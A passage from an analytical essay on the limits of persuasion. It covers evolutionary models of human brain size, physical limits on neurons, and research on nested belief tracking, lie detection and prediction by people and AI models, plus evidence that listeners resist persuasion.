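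Selection could also have made people considerably cleverer without enlarging their brains. Shulman cites a genetic correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and cognitive ability, a measure of how much the same genetic differences affect both. Squaring it gives about 6%, so volume accounts for little of the genetic variation in ability.

Shulman says that doubling the brain would raise its share of the body's energy from 20% to 40%. This is true only if the other organs use less energy. If the body uses 100 units at rest and the brain uses 20, a doubled brain would use 40 out of 120, or 33%. To reach 40%, the other organs would have to use 60 units instead of 80.

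Either way, an adult would have to find or save about 400 kcal a day, which is as much as the difference in daily energy use between people and chimpanzees. The burden would be greater for children, because doubling a five-year-old's brain would raise the child's resting energy needs by half to two thirds.

Shulman thinks the benefit would be too modest to justify this, and says that greater ability raises income by "only one or two percent" today. He gives no source and doesn't say how large an increase in ability he has in mind. If he means one IQ point, then 30 points would raise income by 35 to 81%, enough to buy much more food. Income in a modern economy is also a weak guide to how many children a hunter-gatherer could raise. This calculation doesn't establish that costs and benefits were closely balanced, though that is plausible.

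### A model in which men compete for mates

Social competition might seem an exception to diminishing returns. If your rivals become cleverer, you have to become cleverer to keep up, and there is no obvious point at which everyone is clever enough. Biologists have built mathematical models to see where such an arms race would end.

In *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence* (2006), Gavrilets and Vose simulated groups of 50 to 150 people in which men invent social strategies, copy them from one another and use them to win contests for mates. Genes control how quickly a man learns a strategy and how many strategies his brain can hold. Each strategy he knows improves his chances in a contest. Increasing either ability also lowers his chance of surviving childhood, which represents the drawbacks of a larger brain.

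In the model, learning ability and memory capacity barely change for thousands of generations. Learning quickly is useless without room to store what is learned, and vice versa, so either trait alone only lowers fitness. Eventually some men inherit a little of both, and the two traits then rise rapidly together. With realistic settings, the period of little change lasts 5,000 to 25,000 generations, and the rise takes another 5,000 to 10,000.

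Gavrilets and Vose say that brains stop growing because large brains reduce survival. This is right for learning ability, which levelled off in one set of simulation runs at 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, where the loss of survival balanced the gain in mates. The number of strategies a brain could hold came much closer to its maximum, averaging 54.5 out of 64, but the researchers had chosen that maximum in advance. Under their survival formula, about 10% of children would die from having brains like these.

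The stopping point was also higher when winners could have more mates. When a man who won every contest could have 20 mates instead of 5, learning ability settled at 0.36 instead of 0.30, and the number of strategies at 57.0 instead of 47.5. On this account, the human level of social skill depends partly on how many children a successful man could have, which has little to do with how persuasive a person could be.

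In Gavrilets and Vose's model, more complex strategies won more contests but were harder to learn, so simpler strategies spread faster and crowded them out. This result is relevant to persuasion because it shows that an arms race in social skill can stop while much better strategies exist. However, Gavrilets and Vose warn against applying the model directly to human history, and it leaves out women's competition.

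### A model based on energy

González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about what drove brain growth. In their model, females divide their energy among growing a brain, growing the rest of the body and reproducing. The brain learns skills that bring in more energy. The researchers used human data to set how much energy the brain needs, then looked for the growth pattern that no mutant could improve on.

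Females in the model face four kinds of challenge: looking for food alone, looking for food with a partner, competing alone against another individual, and competing with a partner against another pair. González-Forero and Gardner tried different mixtures of these challenges to see which produced a human-sized brain and body. In the best match, 60% of challenges were looking for food alone, 30% were looking for food with a partner, 10% were competing in pairs, and almost none were competing alone. This mixture produced an adult brain of 1.28 kg, compared with a real average of 1.31 kg for women.

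Cooperation made brains smaller because an individual could rely on her partner's skill instead of using energy to develop her own. Competition could start an arms race in brain size, but it often collapsed. When all her rivals had large brains, a female could win so little energy that she did better to stop putting energy into growth and reproduce early.

The 60, 30 and 10% are estimates from fitting the model, and nobody has measured how ancestral women spent their time. The researchers had also tuned several unknown values, such as the energy memory requires, so that the model matched human growth when females faced only challenges from nature and faced them alone, which favored the ecological explanation from the start. The model contains only females looking for energy, so it leaves out competition for mates, which provides the entire benefit in Gavrilets and Vose's model. The two models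 disagree about social competition largely because they include different kinds of it.

Human-sized brains evolved in the energy model only when extra skill kept paying off well as a young female learned more. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could have had this effect by giving her more to learn. This may sound like support for the first benefit curve, but their formula does level off. A female's chance of success at a challenge is

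$$p = \frac{e^{0.6x}}{e^{0.6x} + d},$$

where $x$ is her skill and $d$ is the difficulty. (The model measures skill in terabytes, and an adult human has 3.92.) For finding food alone, $d$ is fixed at 1.15, so an adult succeeds about 90% of the time. Doubling her skill would raise this to 99%, which leaves little more to gain.

The difficulty of a contest with another individual depends on the rival's skill $y$, with $d = e^{0.6y}$. Two ordinary adults are equally skilled, so each wins half the time, whatever their skill level. Someone with twice the usual skill would beat an ordinary adult 91% of the time. These percentages come from the formula the researchers chose, so they are not evidence about real contests. But they show how a population could stop evolving when nobody was gaining from the arms race, even though a newcomer with more skill could still win easily.

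### Brain growth as a by-product

*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) used the same model to follow evolution step by step. The model reproduced the adult brain and body sizes of seven hominin species, and in the run that led to modern humans, the adult brain grew from about 0.6 to 1.3 kg. In the model, selection acted directly only on the number of mature ovarian follicles, which determined fertility, and not on brain size. Brains grew because mutations that enlarged them also tended to increase the number of follicles later in life.

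This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the model assumes that survival is constant and that fertility depends only on follicles, so selection could act directly only on follicles. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles acknowledge that the result is "perhaps trivial in hindsight". In the model, a brain helps a female get energy, some of which she uses to reproduce, and most biologists would call that a benefit of a larger brain.

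In the model, brains stop growing because evolution runs out of genetic variation that would increase the number of follicles, even though more follicles would always be better. By the end, slightly smaller brains would improve reproductive success, but they don't evolve because the model's genes control how the body divides its energy and don't set brain size directly. A real species could likewise end up with a brain somewhat larger or smaller than the simple balance of costs and benefits would produce.

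The model's path to modern brain sizes is less convincing than its end points. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* compares that path with fossils and finds a reasonable match for our own species. But Neanderthals in the model reach their full brain size much too early, and the brain of *Homo habilis* swings between 400 and almost 1,000 grams before settling.

### Birth and slow growth

A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and walking upright limits how wide the pelvis can be. But most of a human brain's growth happens after birth, so birth limits the size of a newborn's brain more strictly than an adult's. Patel remarks that before caesarean sections, doubling the brain would have killed the mother, the baby or both. That would be true if the newborn's brain doubled too.

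But growing the brain after birth takes time. Chimpanzees reach adult brain size between the ages of 2 and 5, while brain scans put the peak in human brain volume at about 12. McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, explains that when brain growth delays body growth, children stay small, vulnerable and unproductive for longer. Other apes don't prioritize the brain in this way. A lineage can get around the limit on brain size at birth by lengthening childhood, but then more of its young will die before they can reproduce.

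### What the fossils show

Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) found in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* that most of the growth happened within species rather than in jumps from one species to the next, and that it was faster in more recent lineages. This faster growth in the fossil record is roughly the opposite of the gradual slowdown we would expect if human brains had been approaching a fixed limit.

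*Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* also found that brain size relative to body size increased at an accelerating rate. It scored four statistical models, with lower scores being better. The model with both acceleration and a steady trend towards larger brains scored −23.38, while the model with neither scored −14.58. The model with acceleration but no steady trend scored −21.93, so the evidence for acceleration is much stronger than the evidence for the trend.

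Accelerating growth suggests that the size at which brains would stop growing was increasing, as it would if culture kept making brains more useful or easier to feed. Growth could then have stopped because those conditions stopped improving, well before extra brain capacity stopped being useful.

Human brains stopped growing before they reached the largest size that a closely related body could support. Neanderthal brains averaged 1,241 cubic centimetres at one Spanish site about 400,000 years ago, and some later Neanderthals had brains of 1,600 to 1,700, larger than those of most people today. Their mothers were able to give birth to them, and their families were able to feed them. We don't know whether the larger brains made these Neanderthals any cleverer.

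Human brains may even have shrunk. Gavrilets and Vose say that human brain size was stable or fell slightly over the last 35,000 to 50,000 years, while González-Forero and Gómez-Robles date the decrease to the last 10,000 years. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski argued in 2022 that skulls show no recent decline. The energy model produces a decrease of only 20 grams, about 180,000 years ago, so it is weak support for a recent one.

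If the shrinkage was real, it may have happened because bodies became smaller, farming worsened diets, or people could rely more on what others knew. Any of these would change the size at which brains stopped growing, but would not mean that a larger brain had become useless.

### Why hasn't evolution done it already?

Bostrom and Sandberg proposed a test for drugs or genetic changes meant to improve healthy people. They ask of any such improvement, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" If there is no good answer, we should suspect a hidden drawback. Hills and Hertwig raise the same doubt about memory in *Why Aren't We Smarter Already*. Extra copies of a certain receptor in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, would improve it. If better memory had no drawbacks, such a simple change should already have evolved.

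Some of the trade-offs that limited brain growth have changed. Our ancestors were often short of food and had no safe way to deliver a baby with a very large head. Many people now have plenty of food and access to caesarean sections, so a little more brain growth might be worth having, though it would have been harmful before. The trade-offs for attention may have changed too, because our ancestors needed to watch for predators but had no need to concentrate on a page of text for hours.

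An improvement may also serve a goal that evolution never favoured. If a change to the brain won a campaigner more votes but led to fewer children, selection would remove it, even if the campaigner welcomed it.

Evolution also can't produce some designs, because each step has to survive in the generation in which it appears, however useful it would be in combination with a later one. The long wait in Gavrilets and Vose's simulation is an example, because learning and storage were useless until they occurred together. Bostrom and Sandberg advise caution with this explanation, since evolution has often produced things that engineers still can't.

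The test would give good reason to doubt a pill advertised as making people much more persuasive. Selection has probably acted on social skill for a very long time, so easy improvements should already have spread. By contrast, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that fairly minor changes to the brain might greatly improve people's ability at formal mathematics, because there has been little selection for it specifically. This supports the weaker claim that people are closer to their best at dealing with one another than at proving theorems.

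An AI system passes the test much more easily. It runs on electricity and doesn't face famine or malaria. Its developers can train it to persuade whether or not persuasion helps anyone reproduce, and use designs that no series of mutations would have produced.

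## How much better than people could a mind be at understanding others?

A brain made of human-type tissue would run into physical limits even with unlimited food and a very long childhood. These limits help set the biological ceiling, but most of them don't apply to a computer.

### Physical limits on brains

Nerve signals are slow, travelling at about 100 metres per second in the fastest fibres, and they have further to go in a larger brain. Wider fibres are faster, but Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* reports that doubling a fibre's width doubles its energy use and makes its signals only about 40% faster.

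Suppose a brain doubles in volume and keeps its shape. Its long fibres become 26% longer, because $2^{1/3} \approx 1.26$. For signals to cross the brain as quickly as before, they have to travel 26% faster, which takes a fibre 59% wider. The volume of each fibre then grows by a factor of

$$1.26 \times 1.59^2 \approx 3.2.$$

A primate brain that doubles in size also gains about 84% more neurons. If every neuron kept its long-distance connections, the wiring would need nearly six times as much space in a brain only twice as large. (Fibres with a sheath of fatty insulation gain more speed from extra width, but even they would need almost four times the space.)

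Real brains avoid this by limiting connections. Larger brains have more specialised areas, with many connections within each area and few between areas. This saves space, but the remaining long connections seem important. In one brain-scanning study, people whose brain areas communicated most directly tended to have higher IQs.

Smaller neurons would shorten the distances, but they would be less reliable. Heat can accidentally open the tiny channels that neurons use to send signals, and in a very thin fibre, one such opening can set off a false signal. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, calculated that fibres become impossibly noisy at a diameter of about 150 to 200 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). The brain's thinnest fibres probably already send about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would send over 100. Fibres wider than 500 nanometres conduct reliably,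 according to *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*. *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding* calculates that very small compartments in the rest of the cell would also fire constantly by accident, and would have no room for the mitochondria that supply their energy.

None of this sets a fixed maximum. In Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, an earlier version of the same article, Laughlin expects diminishing returns from increasing brain size rather than a hard limit like the speed of light. A bigger brain would use more energy, produce more heat and take longer to send signals from one side to the other.

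Computers have some of the same problems. They produce heat, and a single stray atom can change how a small enough transistor behaves. But engineers can give a computer a cooling system and a whole building, whereas a human brain has to run on about 20 watts inside a skull. Signals in a cable also travel about two million times as fast as signals in the fastest nerve fibres, so they could cover 300 kilometres in the time a nerve signal takes to cross a 15-centimetre brain.

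Whether a larger or faster mind would understand people much better than we do depends on why people misjudge one another. A better mind could avoid the mistakes people make when they fail to use the evidence they have, but no mind could avoid those caused by missing evidence.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Mentalising gets harder when it is nested, as in working out what A thinks B thinks C thinks. Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Is Recursive "Mindreading" Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?* with stories such as the following.

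Peter puts a drawing in a box in the garden while his family is there, then goes indoors. His sister Mary hides it behind a bush as a joke. Mum, Dad and Gran see the wind blow it under the car, but Mary doesn't. Mum goes inside. Dad tells Mary to take the drawing to the kitchen, but on the way Gran suggests Mum's study instead. Mary then meets Peter, and they press the drawing in a book in the living room. Later Peter hides it in his bedroom and tells Mum.

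| Where is the drawing, according to... | Answer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Gran | Mum's study | She suggested it |
| Dad's idea of what Gran thinks | Kitchen | He missed the change of plan |
| Mum's idea of what Dad thinks Gran thinks | Under the car | She left before they discussed moving it |
| Mary's idea of what Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks | Behind the bush | She didn't see the wind move it |
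| Peter's idea of what Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks | In the box | He left before the joke |

People chose from seven places, so guessing would be right 14% of the time. On five-level questions like the last one, they were right only 17% of the time in one experiment and 15% in another, although the story stayed on the screen. A third group could use pen and paper, worked up from one level to five, and could win £10 for getting everything right. They got 45% of the five-level questions right. Even in this group, most people were right on both stories only at levels one and two.

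Earlier research had found much higher scores. In *The ease and extent of recursive mindreading, across implicit and explicit tasks* (2015), O'Grady, Kliesch and colleagues showed 66 students films of acted or narrated stories. The students answered about 90% of questions correctly, with no clear drop even at seven levels. The researchers suggested that following other people's beliefs might be like seeing, which is complicated to describe but easy to do.

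Wilson and colleagues think most of the older questions were too easy to get right by accident. One nine-level question asked whether a statement was true. Of the 16 ways to consider only part of the chain, 14 still gave the correct answer. More than half of the questions in O'Grady's study and one other had similar problems. Wilson's group found that people got 80% of five-level questions adapted from the older research right, but the same people did little better than chance on the new ones.

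I think this is the stronger case. Acted scenes may well be easier to follow than text, but O'Grady's students also did well on stories that someone read aloud, so acting can't explain the whole difference. Dunbar has linked deeply nested mentalising to the evolution of human social life, but *What makes social abilities sophisticated?* (2025) also calls the evidence for it weak.

The difficulty grows quickly with each level. With $A$ people, $L$ places and $R$ levels, the number of possible combinations of beliefs is

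$$AL\,(AL-L)^{R-1}.$$

This gives 4 combinations at level one and 64 at level five for two people and two places, and about 21.5 million at level five for the five people and seven places in Peter's story. Nobody has to consider them all, because the events of the story determine the answer. But people still have to keep track of who saw what, and human working memory is small.

### AI systems and nested beliefs

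In 2023 and 2024, studies reported that GPT-4 was about as good as people at this kind of question. The largest comparison, *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2024), gave people and AI models true-or-false statements about seven short stories. GPT-4 scored 89% and people 90%. On the most deeply nested statements, GPT-4 scored 93% and people 82%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

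The human score measures how often the majority was right. Each of the 29,259 participants judged a single statement, and the researchers counted the human answer to a statement as correct if most people who judged it got it right. If 60% of people judged each statement correctly, the typical person would score 60%, but the human score would be 100%. So GPT-4 may have been further ahead of ordinary individuals than the study suggests.

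The questions were also easier than their number of levels suggests. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures the difficulty of a nested question by counting the different events needed to answer it. In Peter's story, his own belief depends on his hiding the drawing in the bedroom. What he thinks Mary thinks depends on their pressing it in the living room. Adding Mum, Dad and Gran brings in only one more event, because as far as Peter knows, they all last saw the drawing together when he put it in the box. So the five-level question depends on only three events. Most questions on older AI tests need even fewer. On Hi-ToM, a widely used test, only 3 of the 120 four-level questions depended on four separate events.

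You et al. wrote new stories in which every level depends on a different event. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly when no answer options were given.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 58.3 | 31.7 | 58.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
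| Four models, with extended reasoning | – | – | – | 60.5 | 57.9 |

The last row is the average score of GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the written versions of the stories when they could reason at length before answering. Reasoning makes a large difference, so the scores for immediate answers are a poor guide to what these systems can do.

The human scores are a weak baseline because they come from 20 people who answered questions about three stories without being able to reread them. The people in Wilson's experiments could reread, but without extra help they did about as badly at level five. Even with help, a cash prize and a list of options, they reached only 45%, compared with about 58% for the reasoning models without options. The stories were different, so this isn't a direct comparison, but current AI systems are probably well ahead of most people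 at tracking deeply nested beliefs.

They are still some way below the maximum. You et al. also had the models list each event in a story, who saw it, and who knew that they had seen it. An ordinary computer program then looked up the answers in these lists. With extended reasoning, this raised the average score to 83.2% at level four and 85.8% at level five. When the researchers gave the program correct lists for a sample of 90 questions, it got all of them right. So the stories contained all the evidence needed, and people's errors came from failing to use it.

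A mind could demonstrably track nested beliefs much better than people do. This may be of little practical use, because people seldom need to work out what five others think about each other, and they could write it down if they did.

### Are the AI scores real?

A common objection is that AI models may have seen the test questions in training. This was a serious worry with classic tests, in which a character leaves the room and someone moves an object, because psychologists have published versions of them for decades. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) describes an early study in which GPT-4 solved 75% of such problems, about as many as a six-year-old. The objection is much weaker for You's results, because those stories were new.

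Small changes in wording can also change the scores. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman altered the classic problems slightly, for example by making the container transparent, and the AI models of the time often answered incorrectly. But they may have failed at the physics rather than the psychology. A model that doesn't account for a container being transparent will give wrong answers about what people know of its contents, even if it reasons well about beliefs. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes later work in which many of the errors disappeared when researchers spelled out the physical consequences of the changes.

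Scores still depend heavily on the format. When You and colleagues offered seven possible answers, Claude Opus 5.5 went from 35% to 89% on the written stories, while GPT-6 Sol stayed at about 55%. The two formats probably don't measure the same ability in Claude. Some tests also contain mistakes. Hi-ToM gives each question twice, with different instructions, and the two copies have different official answers for 55 of its 120 four-level questions. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that the accuracy of o4-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, fell on this test from 73% at level one to 25% at level four. The test's errors may explain part of that fall.

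These problems make it unwise to rank AI models by a few points on one test, but they don't explain most of the gap between people and the best models.

### Telling lies from truth

People are bad at spotting lies. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined the results of 206 papers, in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without training or special equipment. They were right 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, partly because they tended to believe what they heard. Police officers and other supposed experts did no better than anyone else, and later work found that people hardly differ in this ability.

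Such a low score could mean that people are poor judges or that liars give little away. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, separated the two with a method called the lens model. It splits the correlation between people's judgments and the truth into three parts:

$$0.21 \approx 0.36 \times 0.63 \times 0.93.$$

The first number on the right, 0.36, measures how well observable cues, such as how detailed or plausible a story is, predict whether someone is lying. The second, 0.63, measures how well the same cues predict whether people think someone is lying. The third, 0.93, measures how closely people's use of the cues matches the best use of them.

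If people used the cues perfectly and consistently, the last two numbers would both be 1 and the correlation would rise from 0.21 to 0.36. If the cues revealed lies perfectly but people used them no better than they do now, it would rise to 0.59. So the weakness of the cues limits accuracy more than the way people use them. In 249 studies of other kinds of human judgment, the available cues predicted the truth much better, with an average correlation of 0.80.

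The 0.93 is less certain than it looks, because Hartwig and Bond calculated it from the other numbers instead of measuring it. Under a different assumption about errors, it would be between 0.73 and 0.86, which would still mean that people mostly rely on the right cues. People's theories about lying are worse than their judgments. Around the world, people say that liars avoid eye contact, but eye contact has little effect on whom they judge to be lying.

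In *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* (2014), Hartwig and Bond combined 144 sets of liars and truth-tellers and estimated that a statistical formula using several cues would classify about 68% of new messages correctly. Lies told in serious situations, such as criminal investigations, were no easier to detect than lies told in a laboratory.

Comparing 68% with 54% overstates the formula's lead over people. Hartwig and Bond calculated the 68% from a correlation of 0.42. The same calculation turns people's correlation of 0.21 into about 58%, which is more than they actually score, and reduces the formula's lead from fourteen points to nine or ten. Researchers also fit the formula to many statements from similar situations, already knowing which were lies, and people seldom have that advantage.

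Here too, a mind could do better than people, but the demonstrated improvement is small. A mind that used these cues as well as possible would still get about a third of its judgments wrong. That 68% accuracy isn't a proven maximum, because the meta-analysis excluded machine-learning methods, which might find cues that people have missed.

### Reading thoughts and feelings

Starting in the 1990s, the psychologist William Ickes and colleagues studied how well people infer what a conversation partner is thinking. They filmed two people talking. Each person then watched the film and wrote down what they had been thinking or feeling at particular moments, and the other person watched the same film and tried to guess what those thoughts and feelings were. Strangers scored roughly 20% of the maximum, and close friends and married couples scored about 30 to 35%. Hardly anyone scored above 60%.

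These scores leave a lot of room for improvement in theory, but we don't know how much of it anyone could use. Friends do better than strangers at least partly because they know more about each other, so missing information must explain some of the errors. No observer can detect a thought that leaves no trace in someone's words or face. Differences between observers are more informative, because if some people do much better than average with the same kind of film, the average person is missing evidence that was there. That would show that a mind could do better than the typical person, but not that it could do better than the best people.

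AI systems do very well on written tests of emotional intelligence. In 2025 Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek V3, five standard tests with questions about what someone is likely to feel in a given situation or how best to respond. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in the studies that originally validated the tests. Newer models may do better.

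This shows that it's possible to know more about emotions than the average person does. The tests' correct answers come largely from experts and theories of emotion, so a high score means agreeing with psychologists about how people usually feel. Working out what one particular person feels is a different problem. The tests may also have been in the training data.

### Predicting answers and experiments

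Models can also predict how groups of people will respond. In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments, which measured 476 effects, such as how much a message changed people's opinions. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, and GPT-4 did at least as well as human forecasters. For unpublished experiments, which the model couldn't have seen, the correlation was 0.90.

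That is a good answer to the worry about training data. A high correlation means that GPT-4 was good at telling larger effects from smaller ones, not that it got the size of each effect right. But a persuader choosing between several messages mostly needs to know which will work best. This is fairly good evidence that a mind could do better than people at this task, though the lead over people was modest and the comparison was not with the best human forecasters.

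Predicting individuals is harder, partly because people are inconsistent. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) gave a model transcripts of two-hour interviews with about 1,000 people and had it answer survey questions as each person would. It matched their answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. No single prediction can match both answers when a person changes theirs, so the model was already fairly close to the best possible result on these questions. The result doesn't show how well a person would have done with the same transcripts, so it isn't evidence of superhuman prediction.

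### Understanding someone in conversation

Most of these tests use text, but understanding a live person involves much more. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026) criticises tests of nested beliefs for leaving out what people see and do. An AI system that reads only a transcript can't notice a pause or a raised eyebrow.

How much this matters depends on the task. It may not matter much for detecting lies. In Hartwig and Bond's analysis, lies were about equally detectable face to face and in other settings, and it made no clear difference whether the cues were mostly visible, vocal or in the words themselves. A face or a tone of voice may matter much more for reading emotions.

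A listener can also ask questions. Some studies have found that careful interviewing increases the differences between liars and truth-tellers, for example when the interviewer has evidence that the suspect doesn't know about. So a better questioner could draw out more information and do better than any formula applied to what someone has already said.

Moore and colleagues' planning game showed that older AI models were weak at finding out what someone wanted. Current models may have improved, but tests of nested beliefs can't show whether they have, because their stories already contain everything needed to answer the questions.

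## What limits persuasion apart from the persuader's skill?

A persuader who understands a listener perfectly can still fail to change that person's mind. The listener may not care about the subject, or may trust someone on the other side more. If obstacles like these are strong enough, the task ceiling for persuasion is low, and a mind far cleverer than ours would be only slightly more persuasive.

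### The case for a low ceiling

People who doubt that superhuman persuasion is possible sometimes begin with games. In noughts and crosses, any careful adult can play perfectly, so a genius has no advantage. In chess, a few players beat everyone else. A chess player rated $d$ points above an opponent should score an average of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91 and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. Sceptics think that persuasion is much closer to noughts and crosses than to chess.

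They point out that nobody has a clear record of repeatedly persuading people in different settings. Most famous politicians rose to power only once or twice, perhaps because they happened to suit the time and place. Hypnosis mostly works on people who want it to work. Above a fairly low level of skill, success in sales depends mainly on finding the right customers and approaching many of them.

But the political record is too short for us to learn much from it. Suppose a gifted politician has a 5% chance of reaching the top in any given country, and an ordinary one 0.1%. The gifted politician is fifty times as likely to succeed, yet only one in 400 gifted politicians would succeed in both of two countries, and hardly anyone tries. Alcibiades, an Athenian general of the fifth century BC, did try. Facing trial at home, he won the confidence of Athens' enemy Sparta, then of a Persian governor,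 and then of the Athenian fleet, which made him a general again. All three later stopped trusting him, and he is only one case picked from thousands of years of history.

US President Lyndon Johnson is a better-documented example of how much charisma can vary. According to Robert Caro's biography, Johnson became his party's Senate leader after only four years in the Senate, partly because he was unusually good at working out what each senator wanted. He was much less impressive on television.

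Sceptics also argue that social life is too noisy for anyone to become extremely good at influencing it. Even the best political forecasters beat other people only over fairly short periods. Noise does make skill hard to see and to learn. If one persuader convinces 20% of listeners and another convinces 24%, luck will typically shift the measured gap by about 6 points when each has had 100 conversations. After 10,000 conversations each, luck shifts it by only about 0.6 points, so it is easy to tell who is the better persuader.

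Few people ever have 10,000 comparable conversations and find out how each one ended, but an AI system with millions of users could have that many in a day. So there may be more to learn about persuasion than humans can detect through the noise. But noise does limit persuasion itself when the outcome depends mostly on something else. If a recession decides an election, for example, a brilliant campaign may not change the result.

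The last part of the sceptical case is that people resist persuasion. Someone who doesn't want to change their mind is very hard to persuade, and a tactic that works once may fail when people recognise it.

A persuader can now learn a great deal about each person from what they have written, bought and searched for, but the benefit of using such data looks limited so far. In 2023 Ben Tappin and colleagues tested political messages matched to people's characteristics. On one issue, matching was at least 70% more persuasive than other strategies, but using more than one characteristic brought no clear further gain.

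Another reply is that people's preferences are inconsistent, so a persuader may not have to overcome them. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. When one response was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble, but only 22% chose it when it was described as leading to 400 deaths.

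Considering the same options in a different order can also lead people to make the opposite choice, as in experiments described in *The Argumentative Theory* (Mercier, 2016). But a persuader probably can't exploit this indefinitely. Someone who prefers holiday A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a little for each swap, but most people would notice when they got back to A with less money.

Some critics of the sceptical case accept it for mass persuasion but reject it for private conversation. A speech has to suit everybody, so knowing more than a few broad facts about the audience may help little. In private, a politician could spend fifteen minutes on whatever one voter already cares about. Doing that with ten million voters would take 285 years without sleep, but an AI system could hold all the conversations at once.

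Mass persuasion has its own advantage, though, because people who accept a norm pressure others to accept it. An AI system only slightly more persuasive than people could benefit from this pressure if it talked to most members of a community.

### How listeners came to resist

People probably resist persuasion because listening to others has always been risky as well as useful. Krebs and Dawkins (1984), in *Animal signals*, connect manipulation with mind-reading, by which they mean predicting from small signs what another animal will do. Noble (1999), in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, illustrates this with a dog that runs away when a rival bares its teeth. Reading the rival this way helps the dog avoid being bitten, but it also lets a weak rival manipulate the dog by bluffing.

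Selection should then favour dogs that are harder to bluff, and after that, dogs that bluff more convincingly. Hurd (2010) describes this in *Honest Signaling* as an arms race between manipulation and "sales resistance". This kind of competition may also have helped to enlarge primate brains.

Animals can evolve to ignore signals, which limits how much signallers can exploit their audience. Noble built models in which one animal could inform or mislead another, and signalling evolved only when both sides benefited. In the simplest model, the arms race towards increasingly costly signals never started.

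A little deception can survive if most signals are honest. Hurd compares this to a city in which 5% of $20 notes are forged. People who can't tell which notes are forged can still accept them all but treat each as worth $19. If half the notes were forged, each would be worth only $10, and shopkeepers would have a strong reason to refuse them. Liars similarly depend on enough other people being honest.

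Human listeners can check whether a speaker and a message deserve belief, rather than simply accepting or ignoring what they hear. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, call this checking *epistemic vigilance* and argue that the ability to do it evolved alongside human communication. Without it, they think, people would have been misled so often that listening would have stopped being worthwhile. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, adds that this checking is a large part of why people are honest.

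A speaker deserves trust only if they are both competent and well-meaning, and children start checking for both early. Three-year-olds prefer to learn from people who have been accurate and kind. By four, children can predict that a dishonest person will give them false information.

Listeners also compare a message with what they already believe. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor, and a friend tells you that Gil is 22. Medical training takes too long for both to be true, so you have to doubt either your friend or your belief that Gil is a doctor. Sperber and colleagues suggest that this comparison takes little extra effort, because people have to recall the relevant beliefs anyway to understand the message.

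Whether people believe a claim automatically seems to depend on whether it would matter if the claim were false. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues gave people made-up meanings for words in Hopi, a Native American language, and told them which were false. People who were distracted while being told this tended to remember false meanings as true, which suggested that people believe things automatically and reject them only afterwards. But they had no reason to care what the words meant. In a later study, people judged statements whose falsity would matter, such as that someone was a good father, and the automatic belief disappeared.

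People's poor record at spotting lies seems a bigger problem for the theory. Sperber and colleagues accept that a liar's behaviour reveals little. They think people protect themselves mainly by considering what a speaker knows and wants. For example, you might trust an art dealer's opinion of a print unless the dealer is selling it. This is sensible, but it works only if you can tell what the speaker wants.

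A speaker can use arguments to convince someone who doesn't trust them. According to Mercier, people are lazy and biased when they produce their own arguments but demanding and fairly objective when they judge other people's. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people working alone say that the ball costs 10 cents and find reasons to support that answer, but a good argument from someone else can convince them that the right answer is 5 cents.

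Mercier makes a stronger claim about mass persuasion. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he argues that politicians, preachers and advertisers almost never change public opinion much. He thinks people are too hard to influence rather than too easy.

### When both sides improve

If persuaders and listeners improve together, persuaders can become extremely skilled and still have only modest success. The same thing happens with predators and prey. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, model a chase that the faster animal wins. Running speeds in each species follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the average speed is $\bar{x}$ for prey and $\bar{y}$ for predators, the chance of a kill is

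$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\bar{y}-\bar{x}}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. When the averages are equal, predators catch half the prey they chase. If both species become 10 units faster, they still catch half. But if only the predators become 2 units faster, they catch 92%.

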